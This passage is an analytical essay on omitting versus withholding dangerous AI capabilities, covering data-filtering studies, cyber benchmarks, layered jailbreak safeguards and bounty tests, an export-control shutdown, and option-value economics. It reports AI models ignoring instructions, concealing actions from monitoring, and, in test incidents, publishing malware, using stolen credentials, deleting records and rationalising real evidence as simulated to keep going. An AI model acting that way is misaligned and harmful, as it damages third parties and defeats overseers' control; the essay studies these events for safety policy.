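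Even the DETER figure of two million tokens is small in absolute terms. That might be a few hundred journal articles, and by a rough estimate a single H100 could train a model of this size on them in about a minute. The figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped once a model could predict medical prose as well as an unfiltered one, and a model probably gets much of the way there by learning how medical papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* used WMDP-Bio, which tests particular facts, and models learn those more slowly.

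Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that filtering opens a wider gap in larger models, though the DETER baseline is an exception. It is much less clear whether the gap also gets harder to close. None of the studies used a model with more than seven billion weights, so applying the trends to a model with a trillion means extrapolating more than a hundredfold. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that the trend reverses, with very capable models learning a subject from the few examples a filter misses or from a search result, and no published experiment has settled whether this happens.

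### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

Hacking is the only area where developers have tried something like omission on their largest models and reported scores. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. During training, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, or lower them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just restricted to selected organisations. But Opus 4.7 was also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap the experiment caused.

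For its next models, Anthropic took a simpler approach and left hacking practice out of training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of tests published on 24 July, describes a general-purpose model that the company "did not deliberately train" on cybersecurity tasks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had made the same choice for Opus 4.8. Neither source states that Anthropic filtered security text out of pretraining. The pretraining data for both models presumably included plenty of it, along with enormous amounts of code. These statements cover only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, and may not apply to the later Opus 5.5.

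The system card compares both models with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few trusted partners. Anthropic switched off its safeguards for the tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what a customer could get from them.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firefox: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
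| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any finding | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: exploits with full code execution | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the Firefox test, the model receives a set of known crashes in an old version of the browser and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model has to find a flaw itself in widely used open-source software, with about 830 starting points, and then exploit it as far as it can. The ExploitBench tasks use known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. "Full code execution" means the attacker can run any program through the flaw. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages.

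Anthropic released Opus 5 eight weeks after Opus 4.8. Without deliberate cyber training, the success rate on Firefox rose sixfold between the two models, and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes the skill to general improvement. Moonshot reported the same spillover for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Anthropic did not also try to remove security documents.

The UK AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks, where a model starts with access to one machine and must reach a goal elsewhere on the network. On a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, a result similar to Mythos 5's. On a network with better security, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, though on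 average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small business networks with weak security. Its simulations have no human defenders, so all the models look more capable than they would against a defended network.

### Why the comparison is not an experiment

The remaining gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may be the effect of leaving material out of training. That explanation fits quite well, since Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but turns fewer of them into exploits, and writing exploits seems the more specialised skill. It is also the skill a developer would most like to leave out. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into exploits and chain them into complete attacks. In *Claude Opus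 5*, the commentator thezvi attributes part of Opus 5's weakness at developing exploits to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training.

That may be right, but the models differ in too many other ways for the scores to show it. Anthropic described Mythos 5 at its release as the most capable model it had trained. A stronger general model would probably write better exploits regardless of its security training, just as Opus 5 beats Opus 4.8.

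The strong models may not have had targeted cyber training either. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its abilities came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5, a later model, differently. If it did not, no model in the table had targeted cyber training, and the whole spread from 2 exploits to 132 comes from something else.

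Claude Sonnet 5's results support the idea that cyber skill comes mostly from general ability. Anthropic describes it, too, as a model without targeted cyber training, and it produced no full exploits on ExploitBench and scored 3.3% on CyScenarioBench. Three models without that training therefore produced 0, 2 and 99 full exploits, so leaving it out evidently does not limit how skilled a model can become.

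Moonshot built two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one with the security material and one without, which comes closer to a proper experiment than anything Anthropic has reported. The omitted training might matter a lot at the highest levels of capability. Anthropic reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, but that could be because omission held Opus 5 back or because Mythos 5.1 is a better model overall.

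### Facts that sit in documents and skills that grow from practice

The biology and hacking results can both be true because capabilities differ in kind. The filtering experiments mostly removed facts. A model can't easily deduce which mutations appeared in a particular study of bird flu, because the answer depends on what happened in a laboratory. That answer appears in a few papers and the texts that cite them, and a model trained without those texts has little to work from.

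Protein models give the clearest example. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-weight model got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the others. Knowledge of one family did little to replace data on another. This is encouraging for filtering because it means a developer can remove particular data and expect the model to keep its other abilities.

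Writing an exploit requires some factual knowledge, but it depends much more on general skills like following a program's logic, working out how it uses memory, and trying again when something fails. Reinforcement learning rewards all of these skills whenever a model fixes an ordinary bug. Leaving out hacking tasks removes some specialised practice, but thousands of other coding tasks still build these general skills.

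Filtering has a good chance of keeping a capability out of a model if the developer can identify the documents that teach it and they are few enough to spare, but very little chance if the model learns the capability from, for example, all the code in its training data.

Most worrying capabilities depend on both specific facts and general skills. Making a biological weapon takes facts about pathogens, but also the ability to plan experiments and work out why one failed, which a model could learn from harmless science. Even the protein models showed some spillover from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, about 63% of the way to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training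 and stayed ahead.

Some dual-use capabilities might be so entangled with general knowledge that no method could separate them cleanly. Anthropic names this as an open problem for filtering and for GRAM, a related method it is researching. The hacking scores suggest that exploit writing is one such capability. Whether weapons biology is another is still unknown, and the answer probably differs between a specific recipe and the general competence to follow one.

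### Whether an ignorant model can recognise harm

A common objection to leaving dangerous material out of training is that a model needs to understand a danger to refuse to help with it or to defend against it. A model that was never trained on text about nerve agents might help with a suspicious order of chemicals because it can't recognize the warning signs.

Research on toxic language gives this objection some support. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies by other teams that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data, then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. A model can be rude without any special knowledge, using words that are common in harmless text, and training on toxic text may help it learn what to avoid. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but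 fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests.

For knowledge, the best test comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

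Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model succeeds because it only has to detect words it has hardly been trained on, not understand them. This also limits what such a model can do. In their tests, filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, both part of the removed subject. A model filtered in the same way for dangerous virology might learn to refuse the whole subject, but it would probably be bad at telling a question about a vaccine from one about a weapon.

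A developer can train a separate classifier on the material it removed and use that to recognise danger, instead of relying on the model that answers questions. Anyone who filters training data with a classifier has already built something close to this. With a hosted model, the developer can put the classifier in front of a model that lacks the removed knowledge. Someone who downloads open weights can leave the classifier out, but in that case the developer was already relying on the model's lack of knowledge.

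The objection is stronger when a capability is useful for defence, especially in computer security, where defenders often need the same skills as attackers. Anthropic lets every user of Opus 5 look for flaws in source code, because finding bugs is a normal part of writing secure software. Removing that skill from the model would deny it to programmers as well as attackers.

Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5 but is worse at exploiting them, which is roughly the balance a defender would choose. If omitted training produced even part of that difference, then leaving out exploit practice harms defenders less than leaving out all security training. Some defenders would still lose out, because security teams write exploits to show that a flaw is serious and to test whether a repair works. None of these studies compared a filtered and an unfiltered model on defensive work, so the size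 of that loss can only be guessed. A developer could measure it fairly easily by giving both versions the same set of broken programs to repair.

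## What withholding at deployment protects and what it leaves exposed

When defenders and attackers need the same skill, withholding it has an advantage over never training it, because a developer can give a capable model to defenders and keep it from everyone else. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with its strongest hacking models. Anthropic says their hacking ability comes from general strength in coding and reasoning, which customers want, so it could not easily have left the skill out. Much of the evidence on how the attempt went comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in its safeguards looking strong, although some of what it has published is unflattering.

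### From a closed list to a public release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

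Only selected defenders got access, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered participants up to $100 million worth of free use. On 2 June it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

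In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a public release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later it released a model of the same class to everyone, describing its safeguards in the launch post as "now robust enough for a general release". The company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before launch, so the safeguards may simply have been finished late. That left outsiders little time to test them, and the UK AI Security Institute was still looking for weaknesses on the day of release.

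Anthropic released the June model as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners, both running on the same weights. When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Vetted users have only some of the safeguards removed. Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. In October it introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. A developer that never trained a skill cannot give some users more access to it than others, because the model lacks the skill for everyone.

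### A probe, then a classifier

Anthropic's system card for the two models describes Fable 5's two-stage check for hacking. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces numbers called activations. The first stage is a probe, a small program that checks these numbers for patterns that tend to accompany hacking. The probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to the second stage, a classifier, which is a separate language model. The results from the probe and the classifier together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

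The two stages presumably save computation, since running a second language model on every exchange would require a lot of it. Reading the main model's activations adds little work because the model computes them anyway.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and varied them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic then added attacks that its automated systems had generated. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks, since those would allow large-scale misuse.

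The system also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says Fable 5 launched with a much larger one than any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the check usually obtains only answers that were safe to give. But legitimate users also lose help they could have had. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic temporarily stopped trying to make fine distinctions and sent most requests to Opus 4.8.

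The clearest figure on coverage comes from ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic ran five attempts at each flaw under two conditions, and Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of the 410 runs. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, out of a limit of 300, so a real user would have gotten some work out of the stronger model before the block. The benchmark's requests are also undisguised, so the 407 figure applies to users who aren't trying to get past the safeguards.

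Other testers did try to bypass the safeguards, mainly looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks at once. Some of them attacked a version of Opus 4.8 that had safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, instead of Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
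| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method, and about five more on a universal one | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |

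None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak by the time of release, though the institute thought that changes to its method might lead to one that completed long tasks. The bounty hunters were handicapped because they couldn't automate their attacks through a programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block. An unnamed partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5 and none worked, but the institute needed only hours to develop one that worked on single questions. This suggests the check is much better at stopping known methods than new ones.

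Anthropic expected the safeguards to be imperfect but to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, long enough for the company to notice a serious attempt and respond. It therefore stores all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers. The tests roughly match that expectation. The check stops casual misuse and takes an expert days to get past, after which much depends on how quickly Anthropic spots the attack.

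A user blocked by Fable 5's check can still use Opus 4.8, so the check withholds only the capability that Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8. That difference is large for writing exploits and smaller for finding flaws.

### The shutdown of June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's public release, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order, which restricts the technology foreigners may receive. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time,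 so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the bypass released nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

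If those tests are right, the safeguards had failed on requests that Anthropic blocks mainly out of caution. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was trying to get its product back, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the tests fairly easily. Anthropic also objected to the process. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear rules and technical grounds, and it argued that applying the standard used in this case to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

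The trouble arose partly because the industry had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could discover them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on at least the first of these.

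The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day with a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government withdrew its licence requirement once Anthropic had made several security promises, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list includes earlier government access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

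The episode shows how quickly someone other than the developer can tighten restrictions on a deployed model. Users around the world lost access after one letter on a Friday evening, and nothing similar could have recalled open weights. For anyone worried about misuse, this counts in favour of withholding.

But the order also ended access to Mythos 5 for the defenders among Glasswing's partners, as it did for everyone else, and partners abroad waited longest to get it back. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so partners still using Mythos Preview could presumably continue. A security team that depends on a withheld model needs continuing permission from the developer and, evidently, from the government.

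The order was also unusual because it barred some of the people who work on Anthropic's models from using them. Anthropic's normal access restrictions apply to customers.

### Stolen weights, borrowed access and copied answers

A thief who copied the weights would be free of every gate, just like someone who downloads an open model.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, an April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, describes how the company guards its weights. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which makes copying a file of several terabytes slow and easier to notice. A second employee has to approve requests for access. According to the report, these measures are meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not nation states with advanced attack tools or insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

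In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but could probably speed up a well-funded team of specialists. It also judged that a determined state "could have a significant chance" of accessing the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think states were prioritizing such attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

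These estimates are not based on an actual theft, but they come from the people best placed to judge the security. Theft is also harder to repair than a jailbreak. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the Amazon bypass, but it could do nothing about a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

Unauthorised people have already used a withheld model through a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. About two weeks after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously and still had access. The group reportedly did not use the model for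 cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of activity beyond the contractor's systems.

Keeping a model off the market is the strictest restriction short of keeping it inside the company, yet people who seem to have been mostly curious got past this one on its first day. This is a single incident, but the conditions that allowed it are becoming more common. Anthropic had about 50 partners in April and about 200 in June, and it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. Each new partner makes the programme more useful for defence, but also adds employees and contractors who might share a login. A misused login is less serious than stolen weights because Anthropic can close the account and read what its user did.

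A competitor with a customer account can copy a model by distillation without breaking in. In the launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it had previously identified large-scale attempts to do this with Claude. Fable 5 has a classifier for such attempts and passes the requests it flags to Opus 4.8. The post gives no figure for how many attempts the classifier catches, so the evidence on distillation is much thinner than the evidence on hacking. Distillation is probably also harder to catch, because each request can look harmless and only the pattern across requests reveals the attempt.

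The hacking classifier should at least keep advanced exploits out of a distiller's training data, as Anthropic's classifiers may have done with Kimi K3. But if hacking skill comes largely from coding skill, as Anthropic's and Moonshot's results suggest, a competitor that distils only harmless coding answers should still gain some hacking ability.

### Harm from the developer's own use

A company can refuse to sell a model and still use it internally. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview before any customer did, and the April report states that they used it heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work. This work included research, training other models, and security. People were closely involved in some of it, but not all.

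The report rates the risk this posed as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The assessment covers harm the model might do on its own, such as undermining safety research, planting weaknesses in code, or copying itself to outside machines. It leaves out deliberate misuse by people, such as an employee using the model to attack a target.

Anthropic based its judgement partly on finding no sign that Mythos Preview had hidden goals. It found that the model sometimes ignored instructions in order to get past an obstacle. In fewer than one in 500,000 responses, the model was dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. Anthropic relied on monitoring to catch serious misbehaviour, mostly after the fact, and acknowledged that this works partly because the model lacks information about the monitoring's weak points. Anthropic had also found errors in its own training,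 monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them dangerous at this level of capability, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for stronger models.

A developer can do harm with a model the public cannot use. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests.

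In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

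Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release tests. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, also missed one of the incidents, which happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In June, Anthropic had rated the risk from Mythos 5's own actions as very low. It now says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of such behaviour can be. The independent evaluator METR is investigating all four incidents.

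Anthropic later found that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. These safeguards were built for customers and were not in place during the tests. If a developer left them on during testing, it would learn little about what the model can do. It can, however, properly isolate the test machines, and Anthropic believes this alone would have prevented all four incidents.

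Omission would remove this risk if it worked, since a model that cannot hack cannot break into anything by mistake. A partial attempt is not enough. Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking ability during training, but in another of the four incidents that model attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

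### What the defenders got for it

Anthropic argues that withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start. In June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If a defender fixes a flaw before then, an attacker with a comparable model will not find it.

With the head start, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about six weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Mozilla result is probably the best evidence for the defenders' case, because it counts repairs as well as discoveries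 and includes a comparison with a model that was already public. But the comparison is between two versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

Progress has been much slower on open-source software, which many companies depend on and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans it with its own models and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November count.

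| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

Nearly seven months after the launch of Glasswing, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch. The true share is somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But users may take months to install a patch.

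The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people to do the work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, write it up, design a repair and test it. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some had asked it to slow down. Poor-quality findings explain little of the delay. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94% as real, although Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without that check.

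Many more flaws have been patched where the people who find them also own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, companies used it with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. That is more than three times the number of known patches from the whole open-source effort. For much of this work, having staff available to make repairs seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.

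The open-source counts also overstate what the withheld model contributed, because they cover every Claude model, including public ones. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's published list and found several flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. The maintainer may already have known about the flaw, or another researcher may have found it first. VulnCheck cites a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that another security firm, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Such overlaps weaken the claim that only a withheld model could have found these flaws, though a handful of cases cannot show how common the overlaps are.

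Withholding Mythos Preview probably helped defenders overall, but very unevenly. Browser makers and large companies could fix flaws within weeks of their discovery. Most of the flaws found in open-source software were still unfixed when Opus 5 went on public sale in July. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding such flaws.

Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them also creates a new hazard, because details of the unfixed flaws could leak, as the stored chemical did at Bhopal. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and maintainers had received reports on only 5,087. Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details only when the disclosure period ends. Until then, Anthropic, the maintainers and the security firms that check the findings hold the details, and an attacker who obtained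 them would have much less need for the model.

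## Whether a capability left out is lost for good, and what keeping the option is worth

A developer that withholds a capability has to guard it, but can change its mind later. Anthropic did so when it released a model of Mythos Preview's class in June 2026. If the company had managed to leave the hacking ability out, it would not have had that ability to release once its safeguards were ready.

A developer that leaves a capability out can train the model on the missing material later, and the few relevant experiments suggest that this takes fairly little additional training, at least for factual knowledge. The option to restore a withheld capability is therefore worth less than it first appears. It can even do more harm than good if the developer is likely to use it at the wrong time.

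### The value of waiting

Economists first worked out the value of such an option for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who can preserve wilderness now and develop it later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

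Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. The planner first decides whether to develop the land. In the second period the planner learns what each use is worth and, if the land is still intact, decides again. Someone who ignored the coming information would compare the average value of each use and commit to the higher one. Someone who waits can pick the better use in each case. The option is worth the difference between the two:

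E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

Here E means the average over everything that might happen. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something useless can ignore it and make the choice that already looked best on average.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Preserving the forest yields 320 if its genetic information proves very valuable and 60 if it does not. Clearing it later for farmland yields 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, preserving the forest regardless yields 190 on average, and planning to clear it yields 140. An owner who waits to find out will preserve it in the good case and clear it in the bad one, which yields 230 on average, so being able to decide later is worth 40 more than committing to preservation.

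Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose a factory costs $1,600 and would earn $200 this year, then either $300 or $100 every year after that, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building it now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if earnings rise to $300 has an expected profit of about $773 in today's money, even though the company misses the first year's income. Investing today gives up an option worth $173, which Dixit and Pindyck count as part of the cost of the investment. Fisher shows that their model and the wilderness model are formally equivalent.

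Keeping a capability has option value only if the developer expects to learn something that could change its decision to withhold it. For example, it might learn whether its safeguards survive outside attack, or whether defenders have repaired the flaws that a hacking model could exploit. The model's usefulness inside the company is a separate benefit and doesn't add to the option value.

Withholding a capability may risk a less reversible loss than omitting it. The OECD chapter points out that irreversibility comes in degrees. A cleared forest can grow back and look much like the old one, with a somewhat different ecology, and a developer can likewise restore an omitted capability late and perhaps imperfectly. Withholding comes closer to risking a point of no return, because nobody can recall stolen weights. The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where a government can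 recover neither the money it spends on cutting emissions nor the climate it loses by waiting. When both choices risk something irreversible, the theory provides no general rule in favor of keeping options open, and the answer depends on the numbers.

Those numbers vary a lot even in environmental economics, where researchers have had decades to measure them. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which keeping the option mattered much less than ordinary questions about what a forest is worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to learn more before committing was worth over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

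### A worked example

The following model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A developer must decide now whether to omit a capability from training or withhold it at deployment. Later, the developer learns whether releasing it would be safe.

- With probability *q*, release proves safe and is worth *V*.
- A developer that omitted the capability can add it later at a cost of *K*, but then gets only a fraction *d* of *V*, because the capability arrives late or works less well.
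- A developer that withheld the capability faces a probability *p* of a leak that does harm *L*, and pays *g* to run the gate.

Consider the case where release proves safe. The developer that withheld opens the gate and gets *V*. The one that omitted gets *dV* − *K* if it retrains, or nothing if retraining isn't worth the money. Having kept the capability is therefore worth either *V* or (1 − *d*)*V* + *K*, whichever is smaller. Since this case has probability *q*, withholding is the better choice when

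*q* × min[*V*, (1 − *d*)*V* + *K*] > *pL* + *g*

Suppose *V* is 100, *q* is 0.5, *K* is 10, *d* is 0.8, *p* is 0.01 and *g* is 2. If a developer left the capability out and later needed it, it would lose 20 of the value and spend 10 on retraining, so already having the capability would save it 30. The chance of needing it is one half, so the option is worth 15. If a leak would do 1,000 of harm, withholding adds 10 in expected harm and 2 for the gate, which leaves it better than omission by 3.

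| Case | Value of the option | Cost of withholding | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Leak costs 1,000 | 15 | 12 | Withholding, by 3 |
| Leak costs 2,000 | 15 | 22 | Omission, by 7 |
| Leak costs 2,000, relearning impossible | 50 | 22 | Withholding, by 28 |
| Leak costs 1,000, owner may open the gate wrongly | 15 | 22 | Omission, by 7 |

The two choices are equally good when *L*, the harm from a leak, is 1,300. Nobody can estimate the harm from a leaked hacking or biology model to within a factor of two, so the calculation cannot settle the choice with numbers like these. It is more useful at the extremes. For a capability that could contribute to a pandemic, *L* might be thousands of times larger than *V*, and withholding would make sense only if a leak were almost impossible. Because the harm falls mostly on people outside the company, a developer that counts only its own losses will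 use too small an *L* and withhold capabilities it should have left out.

If relearning were impossible, as in the third row, the option would be worth 50 instead of 15, because omission would forfeit the whole value of a safe release. Permanence may appeal strongly to someone worried about misuse, but it is also the main drawback of omission.

The last row adds the risk that the owner releases the capability when it is unsafe. Suppose that release is unsafe in half of cases, and that in those cases there is a 10% chance the owner releases it anyway, causing 200 of harm. The expected harm is then 10, enough to reverse the first result. Even a 3% chance would eliminate the advantage of withholding.

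The model assumes that leaving the material out of training keeps the AI from learning the skill, an important assumption that favors omission. If the AI picks up the skill anyway from other training material, as seems to happen with hacking, the developer still has a capability that can leak and may not know to guard it. The model also doesn't account for what the developer gains or risks by using a withheld capability itself.

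### What it costs to put a capability back

The model needs values for *K* and *d*, and nobody has published them for a large commercial system. Rathi and Radford suggest that *K* is low for a developer and high for an attacker. They imagine a company that offers a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The company could make the second model by training the first on the dual-use content, which would be "reasonably efficient for a developer", though "still quite expensive for an adversary".

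Their evidence for this is indirect. They trained models with up to 521 million weights and varied when in training the filtering began. Filtering was much less effective when it started late, so a model evidently doesn't need to see all the medical text to learn much of the medicine. But those models saw the medical text first and the filtered text afterwards. A developer restoring a capability would train in the opposite order, which the experiment doesn't test.

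Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closer to measuring it. They trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, leaving out virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They then trained separate copies further, each on about 40 million tokens of one missing subject, mixed with general text to preserve what the copy had already learned. Each copy did about as well on its new subject as a model trained on that subject throughout pretraining. In the worked example's terms, ignoring any delay, *d* was close to 1.

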